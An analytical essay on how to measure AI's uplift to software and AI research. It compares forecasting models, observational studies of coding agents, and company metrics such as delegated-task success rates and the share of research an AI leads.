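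The forecasters also defended publishing a model with so much guesswork, arguing that people who have to plan for AI would otherwise rely on intuition alone. titotal thought the graphs and simulations made the forecast look more rigorous than it was. The 1.1 figure gives some support to both views. It was a rough guess with an unsuitable baseline, but because the forecasters had written it down and published the code, an outsider could work out what it implied.

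The starting value still matters for judging how accurate AI 2027 has been. The AI Futures Project compares several measures with the scenario and finds that reality has moved at roughly 70–90% of its speed. Uplift is much further behind than the other measures, partly because the group has since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. For example, if the scenario began at 1.1 when the true value was 1.05, uplift had to grow to 1.1 just to reach the scenario's starting point.

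### How the newer model sets past uplift

The AI Futures Model replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025. The earlier model counted progress in months at the 2024 pace. The new one simulates effective compute from the growth of computing power, staff and AI's contribution to research. It measures AI's contribution against human researchers working without AI, so the baseline for uplift is the same throughout.

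The model calculates the uplift for 2024, so nobody has to enter it. In the original version, the forecasters specified today's coding uplift and the time horizon of an Automated Coder, the AI that could replace a company's programmers. The model calculated how much effective compute an AI would need to reach that time horizon, then fitted an S-curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve had to match today's uplift and reach 100% at the Automated Coder. The model then used the curve to calculate past uplift from the lower levels of effective compute in earlier years.

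This reduced the speedup on the way to full automation. With Lifland's median inputs, the newer model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the version of the old model in which doublings got quicker. The forecasters attribute about two of those years to AI having a smaller effect on research before the superhuman coder arrives. The effect is smaller partly because of diminishing returns and partly because uplift is lower at intermediate levels of capability. Only about half of the reduction in uplift came from correcting the old code, so even the formula Lifland had intended gave higher uplift than the new curve.

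However, until August 2026 the newer model also counted some of AI's help twice. It treated the current pace of progress, which already included AI's help, as the pace of people working alone, and then added that help again. The AI 2027 model had a similar error with the 2024 pace.

The forecasters' estimate of current coding uplift is also still a judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a change to this estimate "due to passage of time", so they changed it because AI had presumably become more useful, not because a new trial had measured the uplift.

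Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have also let users fit the curve by specifying today's uplift and how quickly its excess over 1 is doubling. The model then calculates when the Automated Coder arrives. This method relies more directly on the past and again requires an estimate of earlier uplift, because the doubling time has to come from at least two dates.

Running the simplified version of this method backwards from Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 in August 2026, with his doubling time of 5 months, gives an uplift of 1.11 in April 2025. That is well below the 1.3 that respondents to METR's survey remembered for the month before. The survey figure refers to value instead of coding speed, so the two needn't agree, but the difference affects the forecast. The survey's rise from 1.3 to 2 in a year implies a doubling time of 6.9 months. At that rate, uplift takes 29 months to grow from 2 to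 Kokotajlo's threshold of 20, compared with 21 months at his doubling time. If uplift in March 2025 was 1.1 instead of 1.3, the doubling time is 3.6 months and the same growth takes 15 months.

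## Which comparisons can separate new tools from earlier ones?

Recent forecasts depend on how much AI helped at two different dates, and at least one of those figures usually comes from memory or judgement. A study that includes both earlier and current tools can measure the difference directly. Several studies have tried this, mostly by following people who already had an AI tool when they got a better one.

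### A trial with three groups

The most direct design is a trial that randomly assigns each task to be done with no AI, only the earlier tools, or the current tools. The imaginary team would finish features at rates of 20, 30 and 60 a month under these three conditions, which gives the total effect (3), the incremental effect (2) and U0 for today's team (1.5). All three numbers come from the same people in the same month, so changes in staff or machines don't distort the comparison, and it doesn't rely on anyone's memory of how they used to work.

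Nobody appears to have published a three-group trial of coding agents. Peng, Cui, Paradis, Becker and their colleagues each compared only two groups. Merali's experiment with translators comes closest, but it did not involve software. METR's two trials together can't replace a three-group trial, because the tasks, the pay and most of the developers changed between them.

One obstacle is that the incremental effect is smaller than the total effect if the earlier tools helped, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. The number of tasks a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/(ln effect)². If the total effect is 3 and the incremental effect is 2, measuring the incremental effect as reliably as the total effect takes 2.5 times as many tasks. If the incremental effect is only 1.2, it takes 36 times as many.

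The researchers also have to decide what counts as "the earlier tools". Unlike a 2024 chatbot, a 2026 agent can run code, and it also uses a better model. Suppose the team would finish 30 features with an old model in a chat window, 40 with a new model in a chat window, 33 with an agent based on the old model, and 60 with an agent based on the new one. The better model alone adds 33% and the agent alone adds 10%, but together they double output. If the middle group used the new model in a chat window, the researchers would measure an incremental effect of 1.5 (60/40) instead of 2 (60/30).

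Researchers who only need to measure how much new tools add to earlier ones can leave out the group without AI. Developers would probably agree more readily to use last year's tools than to give up AI completely, which many of METR's developers refused to do. But the trial would have to keep old models running after AI companies had retired them, and people who have used agents for a year may be out of practice with chatbots.

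### Upgrades among people who already used AI

Without a trial, researchers can look at what happened when existing AI users got a new tool. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the period when the code editor Cursor made its agent the default. He compared organisations that had used Cursor before the agent came out with organisations that did not use Cursor during the study. Merged pull requests in the Cursor group rose by 39% relative to the trend in the other group, according to Schulz's summary on Cursor's website, *The productivity impact of coding agents*.

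The Cursor group already had the editor's earlier AI features, so 1.39 is an estimate of the effect beyond those features. It is accurate only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The estimate is too low if the comparison group started using rival agents at the same time, and too high if organisations that choose Cursor tend to grow faster anyway. Developers don't seem to have simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the average number of lines and files per pull request did not change significantly.

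Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, asked whether agents help less in projects that already used AI. They identified public GitHub projects that had begun to accept pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025, and checked them for configuration files left by AI code editors such as Cursor. They found no trace of an AI editor in 401 projects, and another 117 had the editor's files before their first pull request from an agent. They matched each group with similar projects that had the same history of AI editors but had not adopted agents.

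| Projects | Change in commits (95% interval) | Change in lines added (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier AI editor | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +77% (+44% to +116%) |
| Earlier AI editor | +3% (−14% to +23%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |

The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. In the projects with an earlier AI editor, commits rose by 16–28% around the time of adoption, then fell, and six months later were about 35% lower than they would otherwise have been. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these projects had already made their gains from AI.

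The two groups differ too much for the ratio of 1.36 to 1.03, which is 1.32, to measure the uplift from the AI editors. The median project with an earlier AI editor had 423 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and 740 pull requests, compared with 68 and 122 for the others. Large projects may gain less from agents, whether or not they used AI before, because volunteers have to review every change. The label "earlier AI editor" is also imprecise. Some of these editors already had agents built in, so part of this group may have adopted agents before the study's adoption date. Contributors to a project without configuration files may also have pasted code from ChatGPT.

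*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, finds much larger gains. It measures how each developer's weekly commits changed after they adopted a tool, and subtracts the change for a similar developer in the same weeks one year earlier. The paper uses the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately. Commits rose by 36% for developers who adopted code completion in 2022. They rose by 109% for those who adopted interactive agents in 2025, excluding commits in agents' own pull requests.

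The 109% figure is relative to each developer's own output in the weeks before adoption, so it is close to what the agent added beyond their earlier tools. However, the study has no data on chatbot use, so some of these developers may have gone straight from no AI to an agent.

People also tend to adopt a tool when they are about to do a lot of work. To see how much this matters, the study repeated the analysis for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters made 23% more commits 21 to 30 weeks after adopting it. If that entire increase reflects busy periods rather than Docker's usefulness, correcting for it lowers the estimated effect of interactive agents from 2.09 to 1.7.

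| Study | New tool | Baseline | What it counts | Incremental effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | Cursor's earlier features | Merged pull requests per organisation | 1.39 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents that submit pull requests | AI code editors | Commits per project | 1.03 |
| *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* | Interactive agents | Whatever each developer used before | Commits per developer | 2.09 |

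The studies disagree partly because they average differently. A project's commits include those of contributors who don't use agents, so if one of ten equally active contributors doubles their output, the project's output rises by 10%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* instead averages each person's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who make few commits. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by about 11%. The gain from interactive agents was 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active quarter. The 62% figure is a better guide for a company whose engineers code full-time.

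The incremental effect also depends on what a study counts. With interactive agents, developers changed 741% more lines of code and opened 65% more pull requests, but published only 20% more releases (finished versions of their software). For estimating how much more software reaches users, 1.2 is therefore a better multiplier than 2.09.

Following the same people for longer can help separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early adopters of code completion in 2022 showed no such rise, and their tool's model did not change during the study. This suggests that the later gain came more from the better model than from practice, although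 an agent may take longer to learn than code completion.

### Multiplying separate results

When no study covers all the tools, an analyst can combine two studies by multiplying their effects. If one trial finds that chatbots multiply output by 1.5, and a later one finds that agents double the output of people who already have chatbots, then agents should multiply output by 1.5 × 2, or 3, compared with using neither tool. This works only if chatbots would still multiply output by 1.5 for the people and tasks in the later trial.

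Suppose the later trial always gives 2, but something else has changed since the earlier one:

| What changed between the trials | What chatbots would add in the later trial | Linked estimate | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Users: the later trial has more experienced engineers | 1.1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Tasks: the later trial has longer tasks | 1.25 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Unaided skill: engineers would now finish 16 features by hand instead of 20 | 1.88 | 3 | 3.75 |

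The linked estimate is 3 in every row because it uses the old result for chatbots. Neither trial would reveal the mistake. Errors also build up when an analyst links many generations of tools. If each of five links is 10% too high, the final estimate is 61% too high.

The best-known cumulative figure for coding tools is a linked estimate. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gives a 180% gain in commits from all tools together, which is the sum of 36% for code completion, 109% for interactive agents and 34% for autonomous agents. Adding percentages is correct only if they all refer to the same starting output. But the agents' percentages refer to what developers produced just before they adopted agents, and many of them presumably had code completion by then. For those developers, the combined gain from agents should be multiplied by the gain from code completion. The two methods can give very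 different totals:

| What the study counts | Total effect if percentages are added | Total effect if code completion is multiplied by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 49 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Releases (without autonomous agents) | 1.31 | 1.33 |

Multiplying the gains isn't necessarily right either, because they come from different people. The developers who adopted code completion in 2022 had been making about 18 commits a week, while those who adopted agents in 2025 had been making about 6. Less active developers gained more from both tools, so the 36% gain from code completion may be too low for the people who later adopted agents. An analyst can reduce this problem by multiplying only the gains of similar developers. For the most active quarter of each group, the factors were 1.21 for code completion and 1.62 for interactive agents, which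 multiply to 1.96, compared with 2.84 using the averages for everyone.

Linked comparisons can also overlap. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compares projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not, and Agarwal and colleagues use much the same method for agents. The earlier paper describes Cursor as an agent, while Agarwal and colleagues treat it as one of the tools that came before agents. Multiplying the two results to estimate the effect of moving from no AI to agents could therefore count some of the benefit of agents twice.

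### Giving old and new models the same tasks

Researchers can avoid differences between users and tasks by giving different models the same situations. Anthropic did this with 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026 in which the researcher had taken a detour that did not help. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had the better idea in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview did in 64%.

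Anthropic tested every model on the same moments, chosen because the researcher had gone wrong, so the 13-point improvement doesn't depend on how much earlier tools helped anyone. But it also doesn't measure how much more research people get done. If such detours take up 10% of researchers' time, and a better suggestion always avoids the whole detour, the improvement would save 1.3% of their time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

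A more ambitious test would give an older model all the tasks people now give a newer one. This would probably exaggerate the newer model's benefit to its users. Suppose a task takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with the new model, while the old model can't do it at all. The new model would look ten times as useful, but people who had only the old model would have spent their time on something else. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, which found that better models increase demand for AI. According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, developers sent 44% more messages to Cursor's agent each week after two major model releases, with the increase concentrated in more complex tasks.

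The opposite test, with only the tasks people gave the old model, would probably understate the benefit because it leaves out tasks that only the new model can do. Running both tests would at least show how much the choice of tasks affects the estimate.

In Anthropic's code-speed test, each new model gets the same program, which trains a small AI model, and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

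These multiples measure how much faster the program runs, not how much faster the researcher works. If the original program takes 52 minutes, it takes about 17 minutes after Opus 4's changes and 1 minute after Mythos Preview's. The older model therefore saves someone waiting for the result 35 minutes, and the newer one saves only 16 more. The multiple also depends on how inefficient the original program is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speedup for real training. Engineers have presumably already removed many inefficiencies from the code that trains Claude.

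Fixed tests also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

However, an AI company's researchers also produce better models, so the pace at which its models improve on tests measures research output. METR used this measure in its review of Anthropic and found that progress was about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment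 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also compares with an earlier period, the twelve months before October 2025. Anthropic's staff had Claude Code for more than half of that time. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Because computing power also drives progress, algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, researchers would need to work 4 to 9 times as fast (the squares of 2 and 3). Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

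If the doubling is relative to a year in which AI already helped, the uplift of 4 to 9 is only the effect added since then. With an uplift of 1.3 in the earlier year, the total effect would be 5.2 to 11.7. The size of the acceleration matters more than this correction. If algorithms improved only 1.4 times as fast, rather than twice as fast, the same method would give an uplift of about 2.

### From a share of the work to an uplift

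AI companies also publish figures that seem to need no baseline, such as the share of tasks AI completes alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for tasks its researchers handed to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without human help in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

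To turn these shares into uplift, an analyst needs to know how long people spend giving instructions and checking results, and what happens when the agent fails. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and the researcher does it from scratch whenever the agent fails. The uplift on such tasks would be:

| Time to instruct the agent and check its work | Uplift in March | Uplift in October | October relative to March |
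|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.85 | 1.43 |
| 20 minutes | 1.13 | 1.54 | 1.35 |
| 1 hour | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.26 |

The success rate doubled, but uplift rose by less than half in every row. With an hour of instructions and checking, the March agents would have slowed people down. The real uplift could be higher than in the table, because a researcher can often rescue a failed attempt. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), notes that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The agents may have saved a lot of time on those tasks, but the tasks don't count as completed without help.

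The share of tasks that succeed can also change while the models stay the same. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If a company's delegated tasks were split equally between these two kinds, 52% would succeed overall. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, about 66% would succeed with the same agents. OpenAI found that the mix of delegated tasks changed during 2026, and monitoring was among the categories that grew. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem.

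OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Its researchers didn't necessarily get four times as much done, because an agent may spend a day on something a person could do in an hour, or produce something nobody needs.

Anthropic's figure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which it estimates rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The simple formula, 1/(1 − share), turns this into a rise in uplift from about 1.01 to 1.35. A version that allows for supervision and for AI's help with the other work is

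U = 1/(s × h + (1 − s)/a)

Here s is the share of the work that Claude leads, measured in the hours people would have needed without AI. People still spend a fraction h of those hours on supervision, and AI makes them a times as fast at the rest of the work.

| Supervision (h) | Speed on other work (a) | Uplift at 1% | Uplift at 26% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 34% |
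| 0.2 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.26 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.01 | 2.37 | 18% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. In February, Claude led almost none of the research, but engineers already merged several times as much code as in 2024, and a month later research staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A measure that counts only work Claude leads excludes this help. Using it as uplift would therefore repeat the mistake of setting U0 to 1 and attribute nearly all of AI's benefit to the months after February.

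The formula is also valid only if people would have done the same work without AI. Suppose Anthropic's staff do everything they did before, and Claude leads additional projects that would have taken people 35 hours for every 100 hours of the original work. Claude leads 35/135, or 26%, of the total. The uplift is 1.35 if the additional projects are as valuable as the rest, and 1 if they are worthless.

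Finally, people need to be able to use the time they save. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gives a formula for the most that output can rise when AI takes over part of the work completely but people's effort on the rest stays the same:

maximum uplift = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The formula applies when σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and the share is 26%, the maximum is 1.35, the same as in the simple formula. If σ is 0.25, the study's estimate for software development, the same share gives a maximum of 1.11.
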